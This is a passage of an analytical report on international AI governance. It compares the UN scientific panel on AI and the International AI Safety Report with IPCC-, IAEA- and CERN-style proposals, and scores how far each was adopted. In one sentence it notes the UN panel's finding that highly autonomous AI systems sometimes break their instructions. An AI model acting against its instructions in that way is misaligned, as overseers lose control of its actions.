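The AI reports are also politically easier for their sponsors. No government has committed itself to the reports' findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting its own delegates. But the IPCC's procedure has not kept every government in the panel either, as President Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026.

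The Safety Report and the UN panel both have few funders. The IPCC also relies on voluntary contributions, but it has received them from many governments over several decades. The Safety Report depends mostly on one government, which also provides its secretariat. The UN panel has three donor governments and a foundation, and the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The panel could therefore lose its mandate before its members' terms end in February 2029.

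A yearly cycle suits AI better than a cycle of six or seven years, but it may still be too slow. If the UN panel's figure is right, the length of software tasks that AI can manage grows roughly three to eight times between annual reports. OpenAI announced o3 after Bengio's team finished writing the 2025 Safety Report in early December 2024, and the model's test results were strong enough that Bengio had to add a note before publication. The UN panel stopped collecting figures in May 2026, and Ressa said at the July launch that this already felt like a while ago.

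A report with recent figures can also contain old evidence. Bengio pointed out at the same briefing that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years to complete, so a report published in 2026 may describe last month's models alongside the effects of 2024's models on work. Because the panels can only review published research, the yearly cycle helps much more with capabilities than with social effects.

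Working quickly also leaves less time for checking than the IPCC's slow rounds of review allow. The UN panel's members wrote their report in about a month and a half and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint is that the two bodies duplicate each other. They share a leader, publish about five months apart and describe many of the same risks. The UN panel also takes its central theme, the "evidence dilemma", from the Safety Report. In this dilemma, governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. The best reply is that the remits differ. The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and mostly its risks, while the UN panel also examines benefits and the position of countries that will never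 train a frontier model. Those countries had little part in Bletchley, but they help appoint the UN panel's members. Having two bodies also has some practical value, since either could easily lose its funding or its mandate.

The panel's independence is harder to judge. Four of the 40 UN panel members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Oweke doubts that the panel can be fully protected from the industry's influence. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that rich countries and a foundation paid for a report that is supposed to serve everyone, but describes this as normal for international bodies and perhaps even useful, provided that poorer countries gain a real share in the work.

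Oweke writes that governments did not want to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because they feared that UN agencies would use the panel to compete for influence. They asked for support from across the UN instead. Yet that office coordinates the secretariat, and the preliminary report lists its head as the coordinator. The staff who helped with drafting came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on content. That is a sensible protection, as are the disclosure rules and the limit on members from one employer. There is no evidence so far that a donor, a company or a UN office changed the panel's findings, though these protections do not prove that it is free of influence.

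*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) also criticizes the panel for defining AI without mentioning the people who build and train it. Salvaggio argues that earlier OECD and EU definitions had already begun to move in this direction, and that the wording matters because governments will reuse it. He grants that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". Bengio likewise told reporters at the launch that people develop the technology under rules and incentives that they can change. These statements answer the criticism of the panel's views, but the definition is still the part that lawmakers are most likely to copy.

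The largest doubt is whether either report changes what governments do. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, noting that the US government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models and restored them only the night before. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's job. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science of climate change without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and mentioned the political fights over the IPCC's summaries. He said that people who had seen those fights had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart, and that the Global Dialogue would deal with policy. Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

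Her argument has had little success in Washington so far, as the February vote showed. The panel also sometimes gives advice itself. The preliminary report calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, which is close to a recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an Italian account of the panel's first thematic brief, describes the members urging governments to introduce protections for AI agents without waiting for scientists to explain exactly how accidents happen. Many people would agree with that advice, but the more advice the panel gives, the easier it becomes for hostile governments to treat its findings as politics.

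The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, and in September 2026 its co-chair Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council. He was the only speaker from outside the industry apart from state representatives, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. However, as far as published accounts show, no government has yet adopted a rule that it publicly credits to either report. The lack of such rules is weak evidence of failure, because the IPCC took much longer than three years to become influential.

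### Did the proposals lead to the panels?

Both bodies were set up late enough for the 2023 proposals to have influenced them. For the Safety Report, there is little other evidence of influence. Sunak's officials were probably planning the summit before the October article appeared, and nothing shows that it affected their plans, so the article is at most a possible influence.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the UN panel. Bremmer and Suleyman argued for an IPCC-like body in August 2023, and Bremmer joined the High-level Advisory Body that autumn, about a year before it recommended the panel. Under the tests set out earlier, a shared author makes the influence probable. However, the Franco-Canadian plan of 2018 predates both articles, and anyone who wanted such a panel could have taken the idea directly from the IPCC.

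### The score

The table compares the two bodies with the Commission on Frontier AI and the October article's proposal, and uses the IPCC as the benchmark on points neither proposal covers.

| Feature | Safety Report, strict | UN panel, strict | Both, lenient | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both assess the evidence for governments and have published results. |
| Powers | 2 | 2 | 2 | The proposals asked for advice, and both bodies can publish it freely. |
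| Membership | 1 | 1 | 2 | The US government backs neither now. A lenient rater counts the American scientists who take part and the wide spread of countries. |
| Legal form | 0 | 2 | 2 | Summit statements support the Safety Report, but no signed text does. The UN panel has a General Assembly resolution. |
| Resources | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both have staff and some money, but few donors and no secure budget. |
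| Total | 6 | 8 | 9 | |

The proposal is rated "adopted" because the UN panel scores 8, with full marks for function. The Safety Report alone would be rated "adopted in part". It has done more assessment than the panel so far and loses points mainly on legal form, which the score may weight too heavily here.

The strict score of 8 is only just enough. A harsher rater could lower it to 7 by giving the UN panel 1 for function until its first comprehensive report appears in 2027, or by counting the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments as a power the UN panel lacks. Full marks seem fairer in both cases. The panel has already carried out the proposed task once, across seven subject areas, and the October article called for scientists to be in charge, so the lack of a government veto fits that proposal better than the IPCC's procedure would have.

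## The IAEA for AI

The IAEA for AI was probably the best-known proposal of 2023, but it was not adopted, while the scientific panel went ahead. The main reason is that inspectors have to enter buildings that governments and companies would rather keep closed, whereas a panel only has to publish. By late 2026 no international body had the right to inspect an AI company. The new organisation that looks closest to the proposal, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has a different purpose.

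### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. States founded it in 1957, and it is based in Vienna. Its statute requires it to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check, as far as it can, that nobody uses that technology for military purposes. All members meet once a year in a General Conference. A Board of Governors with 35 member states makes most of the important decisions, including whether a country has broken its obligations. A Director General runs the staff, including the inspectors.

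Joining the agency does not oblige a country to let inspectors in. That duty comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to negotiate towards disarmament. The five don't have to accept inspections, though each has volunteered some civilian sites for them.

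The IAEA's checks resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors count and weigh the items, take samples, check seals and camera recordings, and compare what they find with the government's records. They want to know whether a "significant quantity" is missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

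An audit of declared material can miss material that a government never declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learnt its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country gives much more information and inspectors can visit places outside the declared list. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

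When inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the Board. The Board can tell the government to fix the breach, stop the agency's technical help and suspend the country's membership rights. It also reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The IAEA has no other means of enforcement, so it depends on other governments to act on what it finds. The five governments with a veto are the same five that the NPT exempts from compulsory inspection.

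The IAEA's record is mixed. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the London institute Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis call the agency's safeguarding extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and credit it with helping to reverse the behaviour of every country it caught except North Korea. Quartz was more critical, noting that North Korea left the agency in 1994 and that in 2019 the then Director General complained of budget cuts and trouble keeping up with inspections. Events in Iran have since weakened the favourable view. In June 2025 the agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

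### What OpenAI's founders asked for

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote a post about superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected that the world would "eventually" need something like the IAEA, with authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed them, and set the level of security around them.

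OpenAI expected that, before an agency existed, companies would voluntarily adopt some of what it might later require, and individual countries would then put the same requirements into law. Its founders also suggested a yearly limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve, backed by an organisation of this kind. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and to let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

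Although the founders named the IAEA as their model, they asked for more than the IAEA can do.

| | IAEA | The authority OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a project under oversight | Nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons | Capability or computing power above a threshold |
| What it inspects | Declared material and sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | The AI systems themselves |
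| Safety standards | Writes them, but for most national programmes they are advice | Tests whether systems comply |
| Power to limit a lawful civilian project | None | Limits on deployment, minimum security |
| What countries get in return | Civilian technology and technical help | Not specified |
| What happens if a country refuses | The Board reports it to the Security Council | Not specified |

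The last two rows cover most of the politically difficult questions, and the founders left both open. They also gave no figure for the threshold, but they placed the systems of the day below it, judging their risks to be in line with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI's products would therefore not have been subject to the agency, so asking for one placed no burden on the company in 2023. That doesn't show that the founders were insincere, but it makes the request weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept once its products were subject to inspection.

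The post's objection to stopping superintelligence also applies in part to its own proposal. The founders rejected stopping it partly because that would take something like a global surveillance regime. But an inspectorate would also have to know about every project above its threshold, wherever it is. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would be enough, but this differs from the regime they feared only in degree.

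### Guterres's endorsement and what the UN did with it

On 12 June 2023 António Guterres told reporters that the loudest warnings about AI were coming from its developers and that the world should take them seriously. The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* quotes him as "favourable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA, a model he found "very interesting". But he said that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". His endorsement therefore did not commit any state to creating the agency, and the member states included those whose companies it would inspect.

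Guterres could appoint advisers without a treaty, and Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reports that in the same remarks he announced a high-level advisory body to prepare initiatives the UN might take. The UN had first suggested an advisory body in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, so the idea was not a response to OpenAI. By the Security Council debate in July he was speaking more broadly, welcoming calls for a new UN entity and naming the civil aviation organisation and the climate panel as models alongside the IAEA.

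The High-level Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023. Its members chose to discuss what global institutions should do before deciding what form they should take. They listed seven functions, beginning with scientific assessment and ending with compliance and accountability, which they said needed the strongest institution. They did not rule out binding rules and enforcement at the global level.

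The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. The members served as individuals and claimed broad agreement on the text, without expecting everyone to endorse every point. Besides the scientific panel, the capacity network and the fund, they recommended a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency because they thought the risks did not yet justify one. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might need to consider a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

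This was a reasonable answer given the evidence in 2024, but the advisers did not define how serious or concentrated the risks had to become before an agency was needed, or say who would decide. They also did not draft a statute in advance. States could therefore accept every recommendation without ever reconsidering whether to create an agency.

OpenAI's leaders also sounded less sure about oversight for a time. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He was talking about national rules, so he did not strictly contradict the 2023 post, but approval before release is close to the limits on deployment that he had wanted an international authority to set. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he again said that the world might need something like the IAEA. The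 role he described, coordinating AI internationally and reacting quickly to changing circumstances, was milder than inspection and audit.

The comparison came up again in the contest to succeed Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared on 16 September, just before a week of meetings where world leaders were expected to focus on AI. Regulating AI like nuclear weapons could mean an inspectorate, a ban on certain systems, or a treaty between the two or three leading powers. A new Secretary-General would also face the condition that Guterres stated in 2023, since the office can lend an agency prestige but cannot create one.

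### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded an intergovernmental organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), he presented it together with a thirteen-point plan for international work on AI, including its safety. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present.

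Eight more joined soon afterwards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members, of which sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, India, Japan, Britain or any EU country. A Chinese government centre estimates that the members have nearly half the world's population, but this looks too high, since their populations total closer to 40 per cent.

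China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily, and Xinhua reported three days later that China was the first country to do so. By then the organisation had 38 founding members. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would keep working to get it running, focusing on cooperation and training for developing countries, so it was not yet fully in operation.

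WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the organisation's priorities as training and access to technology, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software.

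None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, demand an audit, test a model or hold back a release. China's foreign ministry and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) name safe AI as an aim but describe no procedure for checking it. The omission fits the organisation's origins. SESEC traces WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, whose principles include respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and a government that starts from that principle is unlikely to ask for foreign inspectors.

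CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, sees WAICO more as a way for China to share AI capabilities, gather partners and build steady support for its positions at the UN than as a way to write rules. Its analysts think Washington's quick policy changes on access to American models make China look like the more predictable partner. Their account of why countries joined seems right, and it means WAICO resembles the half of the IAEA that spreads technology. It is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative than to anything OpenAI asked for. SESEC leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards in practice. If they did, WAICO could shape regulation without carrying out inspections.

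WAICO also operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing. The IAEA, by contrast, reports to the General Assembly and can take a case to the Security Council.

### Whether the nuclear analogy holds

Afina and Lewis objected to the whole comparison in June 2023, two weeks after Guterres spoke. Their two main arguments concerned the evidence of danger and what an inspector could check.

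Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities twelve years before the IAEA opened, so nobody had to argue that the danger was real. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a comparable risk from AI. They feared that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from documented harms, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries. Their argument is somewhat weaker now that the UN's scientific panel has reported that highly autonomous systems sometimes break their instructions. But that finding is far from demonstrating a threat to humanity, and an inspectorate created on today's evidence would depend on forecasts much more than the IAEA ever did.

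Their second argument was that nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is essentially software. If someone takes plutonium from a store, the stock no longer matches the records, but copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) leaves the original in place. Once a company has published the weights, inspectors have nothing left to guard.

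Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, accepts that software is hard to count and proposes counting the hardware. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a large training run is hard to hide. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that another such jump is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of the leading chips of 2024 and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Very few companies could pay for it.

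He adds that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

Belfield's answer works for training runs at the frontier but gets weaker after that. He says his scheme would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on scale, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learnt to spread training over many sites. Part of this was already visible in 2023, when OpenAI's founders wrote that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of developers was rising. A threshold set to catch this year's most dangerous model will miss an equally capable one that a smaller company trains more cheaply a few years later. Lowering the threshold would catch it, but the agency would then have to inspect many more firms. So the agency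 would probably delay the spread of dangerous models rather than control it permanently. Verifying a limit on computing power is a separate technical problem, which the proposals for compute caps had to address.

An AI agency that monitored only training would have fewer places to watch than the IAEA, though people often assume the opposite. The IAEA's safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, while Belfield thinks that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest AI companies. The agency would have too much to monitor only if it also had to track how people use the models, which happens everywhere and looks much the same whether the user is a bank or a criminal.

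Separating civilian from military work is a harder problem. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons use around 90 per cent, so an inspector with a sample can tell them apart. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army without any change to its weights. Governments are also unlikely to open military AI projects to foreigners. They did not open their nuclear weapons projects, and they do not allow even the UN's scientific panel to study military AI.

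An exact copy of the nuclear system would also exempt the established powers. In AI those are the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with them. It would lack the kind of reward that the nuclear system offers. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly because they wanted reactors and medical isotopes that others could supply, but the United States already has the best models. The two countries might still accept inspectors so that each could check on the other, but that bargain would look more like the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow than like the IAEA.

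Afina and Lewis suggested other models. For regulating products, they favored the American Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. For an international body, they pointed to the IPCC or an expanded International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise binding regulations on the use of radio. The institutions that governments created after 2023 are closer to this advice than to OpenAI's. That doesn't prove the advice persuaded governments, since an advisory body was also by far the easiest kind to create.

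### Belfield's paired agency and chip agreement

Belfield tried to supply the missing bargain by linking an International AI Agency to a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would support the agreement as the IAEA's inspections support the NPT. Each country would first require its own companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the run's risks, protect their models from theft, and report on the use of large data centres. Companies would eventually also need approval to release the riskiest systems. The agency would help make these national regulations consistent and check that they worked. Under the agreement, only countries whose regulations met the agency's standard could import the most advanced chips.

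Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield wanted both institutions to grow by small steps:

- For the agency, governments would test models through their national AI safety institutes, link the institutes in a network, work out safeguards at the AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and only then try out inspections of data centres.
- For the chips, they would give each advanced chip an identity number and enter it in a register, track who holds it with random audits, add security features to the chip itself, and finally tie the system to the agency's safeguards.

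This design is much better than simply citing the IAEA as a model, because it gives inspectors something to count and gives countries a reason to let them in. Its weakness is that access to chips is a strong incentive only for countries that have to import them. The threat of losing access would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government controls their export. The offer might attract China, which cannot freely buy the best American chips, but only if the United States agreed to sell them to a rival once it was certified. Otherwise China has a strong reason to make its own, and each advance it makes reduces what the agreement can offer.

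American policy then moved away from the scheme. Belfield wrote that frontier regulation had become US government policy, relying largely on President Biden's executive order, which required companies to report their biggest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a rule that sorted countries into groups for access to advanced chips and attached security conditions, the closest any government has come to the chip agreement. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Belfield had said that building his institutions could take years or decades and that the first steps had already been taken, but within nine months the US government had reversed two of them.

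### The score

The table compares WAICO with the agency OpenAI's founders asked for, because it is the only new intergovernmental organisation that could count as that agency. The founders did not specify legal form, membership or resources, so the table compares WAICO with the IAEA on those points.

| Feature | Strict | Lenient | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 | 0 | WAICO offers training, access and common technical standards. Its published tasks include no inspection or audit of AI systems. |
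| Powers | 0 | 0 | No account of the agreement describes a power to demand access or to limit deployment. |
| Membership | 1 | 1 | China is a member, but the United States is not. |
| Legal form | 1 | 2 | States signed a founding agreement, as they did for the IAEA. A strict rater holds back a point because only China is known to have ratified it. |
| Resources | 0 | 1 | It will have a headquarters and a secretariat in Shanghai, but it is still setting up. |
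| Total | 2 | 4 | |

The lenient total of 4 would normally mean a rating of "adopted in part". The rule about function rightly prevents that here, because having a treaty and an office in Shanghai does not make WAICO an inspectorate. The request also had little influence on WAICO. Although WAICO came later, its stated origin is China's own 2023 initiative, and nothing connects it to OpenAI's post.

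The verdict for the IAEA for AI is "replaced by a substitute". The substitute is national institutes' testing of some frontier models, together with companies' own pledges, rather than WAICO. These cover part of what the inspectors would have done. A rater could fairly object that "unadopted" is more accurate, since the point of the proposal was an international authority with the power to say no, and no institute or pledge provides that. The choice depends on whether one sees testing or authority as the main purpose. OpenAI's founders described voluntary steps by companies, followed by action by individual countries, as the way towards an agency, which slightly favours "replaced by a substitute".

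## The CERN for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's founders wanted inspectors, while other people wanted a shared laboratory, usually called a CERN for AI. The laboratory looked easier to achieve because governments often fund joint science and an ordinary laboratory doesn't need the right to enter anyone else's building. By late 2026, governments had bought a lot of computing power for AI researchers but had not built a joint laboratory, partly because the name covered four plans with little in common: shared computers for academics, a European rival to the American companies, an international safety laboratory, and a single secure site with a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

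### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN after the Second World War, when many of the continent's best scientists were leaving for the United States. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European AI laboratory confederation CAIRNE, explain that no European country could rival the American or Soviet programmes alone, so the twelve pooled their money.

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in force since 1954, limits the organisation to basic research, mainly on high-energy particles. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. In return, member states can withhold any information they think would harm their security if shared.

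Each CERN member pays according to its national income, averaged over three years, and CERN's Council resets the scale every three years. Countries that join later also pay towards what the others have already built. CERN's *2026 annual contributions* come to 1,232 million Swiss francs (about €1.3 billion) from 25 member states. Germany pays 20 per cent, Britain 15 per cent, France 13 per cent and Estonia less than 0.2 per cent, but each has one vote in the Council. The Council decides most matters by simple majority, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority and admitting a new member needs a unanimous decision.

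These rules suit particle physics, where nobody sells the results and members give up little by publishing them. Frontier AI models are commercial products that militaries also want, so the same rules would require governments and companies to give up far more. CERN also has no legal monopoly, so any country may build a bigger accelerator, but the expense deters them.

### Four plans under one name

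The label "CERN for AI" is older than ChatGPT. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces it to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale that would share its results globally. European researchers separately called for pan-European AI laboratories in two open letters. One of the letters came from the confederation that Hoos and Irgens now lead, which has since adopted the CERN label.

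The plan for shared computers required the least from states, which would pay for the machines, choose a site and agree on who could use them. The best-known version was LAION's 2023 call for a public machine with 100,000 advanced processors. According to a Chatham House essay, a shared facility could also bring in researchers from countries without enough computing power. If the facility also studied the safety of frontier models, it would need privileged access to companies' models, which is much harder to get than funding.

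A European rival to the American companies would need much more money, and governments would have to agree to spend it in only a few places. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is the fullest design, published in September 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposed a publicly funded institute with one main research site and no more than five computing campuses. The institute would back three to ten research programmes on trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematically provable limits.

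Juijn and colleagues estimated that a CERN for AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years. Of that, €13 billion would go to chips, €5 billion to the equipment connecting them, €6.5 billion to buildings and cooling, and €2.5 billion to energy and other running costs. The remaining €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. Other proposals for a large European AI project ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. Most member states would be paying for machines in another country. Juijn and colleagues thought this was unavoidable because the chips training a model have to exchange data very quickly, and spreading them across the continent would slow the work too much.

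Ho and colleagues proposed a safety laboratory, the AI Safety Project, as one of their four models. It would bring together leading researchers and give them plenty of computing power to work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. They argued that safety research may be underfunded because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. They expected the American and British governments, the leading companies and civil society groups to start the project, and did not insist on a treaty. So states would mainly have to provide funds and help negotiate access to the companies' models.

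Ho and colleagues suggested limiting researchers' access to models to what each kind of research needs. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities can often use the same interface as customers. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil thought that a group of like-minded, technologically advanced countries, or a consortium of companies and research institutions, would run a CERN for AI better than the UN. He also mentions that Sunak had called for a body like CERN, although the Bletchley summit led to a scientific report instead.

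The most ambitious of the four plans was *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper proposed that one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Companies could still make narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

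Member states would have to ban large training runs everywhere else, make cloud-computing companies block them, and check on one another. They would also refuse to sell advanced chips to non-member countries. Scientists at the facility would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and limits on where they could work afterwards. In return, every member would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral site such as Singapore.

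Hausenloy and colleagues proposed banning training above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure training. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about ten times as many to train GPT-4, which it released seven months before the MAGIC paper. The ban would therefore have stopped the leading companies from training even another model like the ones they were already selling. Most of these companies were American, so the United States would have had to give up the most. Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to discuss whether this was politically possible.

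Their case for secrecy is also weak. They say the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, stayed secret with about 130,000 people working on it, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the bomb's design. A laboratory with staff from many rival countries would be harder to protect.

Unlike CERN, whose members publish their research and leave others free to compete, MAGIC would keep its research secret and forbid anyone else to do it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a CERN for AI could be one of the largest expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government might gain control of the technology. That warning doesn't apply to a computing centre for academics. People who argued about "a CERN for AI" without saying which kind they meant often had different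 institutions in mind.

### What governments paid for

Governments that wanted academics to have more computing power mostly bought it for their own country's academics. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, in which federal agencies and companies give researchers computing time. Britain raised the budget of its AI Research Resource to £300 million at the time of the Bletchley summit. The main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in its 2024 budget, and India subsidises computing time for researchers and start-ups.

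The EU came closest to sharing computing power. Through EuroHPC, a joint body for buying supercomputers, its members run a network of AI Factories, which open public machines to researchers and small companies. The network had 19 AI Factories by July 2026. But the machines were small by industry standards. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips across EuroHPC's eight supercomputers in 2024, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Neither EuroHPC nor the American scheme began as a response to the calls of 2023, since EuroHPC dates from 2018 and the American scheme grew out of a law that Congress passed at the start of 2021.

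In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, also proposed a larger project, a European AI Research Council where countries could pool resources as they do at CERN. Two months later The Next Web (2024) reported that details were still scarce.

In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources. Of this, €20 billion was for gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI models. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* quotes her as saying "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva", but reports that the whole €200 billion was for gigafactories.

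The Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), the body meant to fulfil the promise, on 3 November 2025 in Copenhagen. RAISE helps scientists in other fields use AI. Science Business (2025) reported that RAISE would receive €107 million in grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, including a €30 million call for AI models in areas such as materials science and climate change.

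Another €600 million would go from Horizon Europe to the gigafactories. Science Business described this as diverting money from research, but Damiani wrote in *European Commission launches 'RAISE' to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* that it would buy scientists guaranteed time on the machines. Both descriptions can be true, and whether the money helps science will depend on how much time it buys.

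The gigafactories took longer. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) describes a tender for up to seven of them, which opened on 30 July 2026. The EU and national governments offered up to €10 billion and expected companies to add at least €20 billion. Bidders had until 12 November, and the EU expected to choose the winners by early 2027.

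| | Money | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | About €1.3 billion from member states | 2026 alone | One international laboratory |
| The design by Juijn and colleagues | €31.5 billion | Three years | A research institute with up to five computing campuses |
| RAISE | €107 million, plus €600 million for computing | Mostly calls in 2026 and 2027 | Grants, a secretariat and computing time |
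| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Not yet fixed | Up to seven data centres, led by companies |

RAISE's €107 million is about what CERN's members pay in one month. Even with the €600 million, the total is about 2 per cent of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary. Their design would cost roughly eight times as much per year as CERN, so a CERN-sized budget would not fund a leading AI laboratory. They wanted the laboratory to match the top companies by 2026. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft alone was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. A laboratory planned today would probably cost more.

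The €30 billion for the gigafactories is close to what the proposed institute would cost, but at most a third of it is public money, and most of the computing will go to other users. In an October 2025 press release, *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations expected member states and businesses to control at least 83 per cent of the computing. Europe may therefore spend about as much as the think tank recommended without getting the research institute.

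### The argument over the name

Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words". They list six things that made CERN succeed: a treaty, independence from companies and from any one government or institution, a governing body with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, a single site, and scientists who return home with what they have learned. RAISE may help a little with the last of these, because one of its planned grants is €30 million for a network of doctoral students. It has no treaty and no site, and its money comes from a research programme that ends in 2027.

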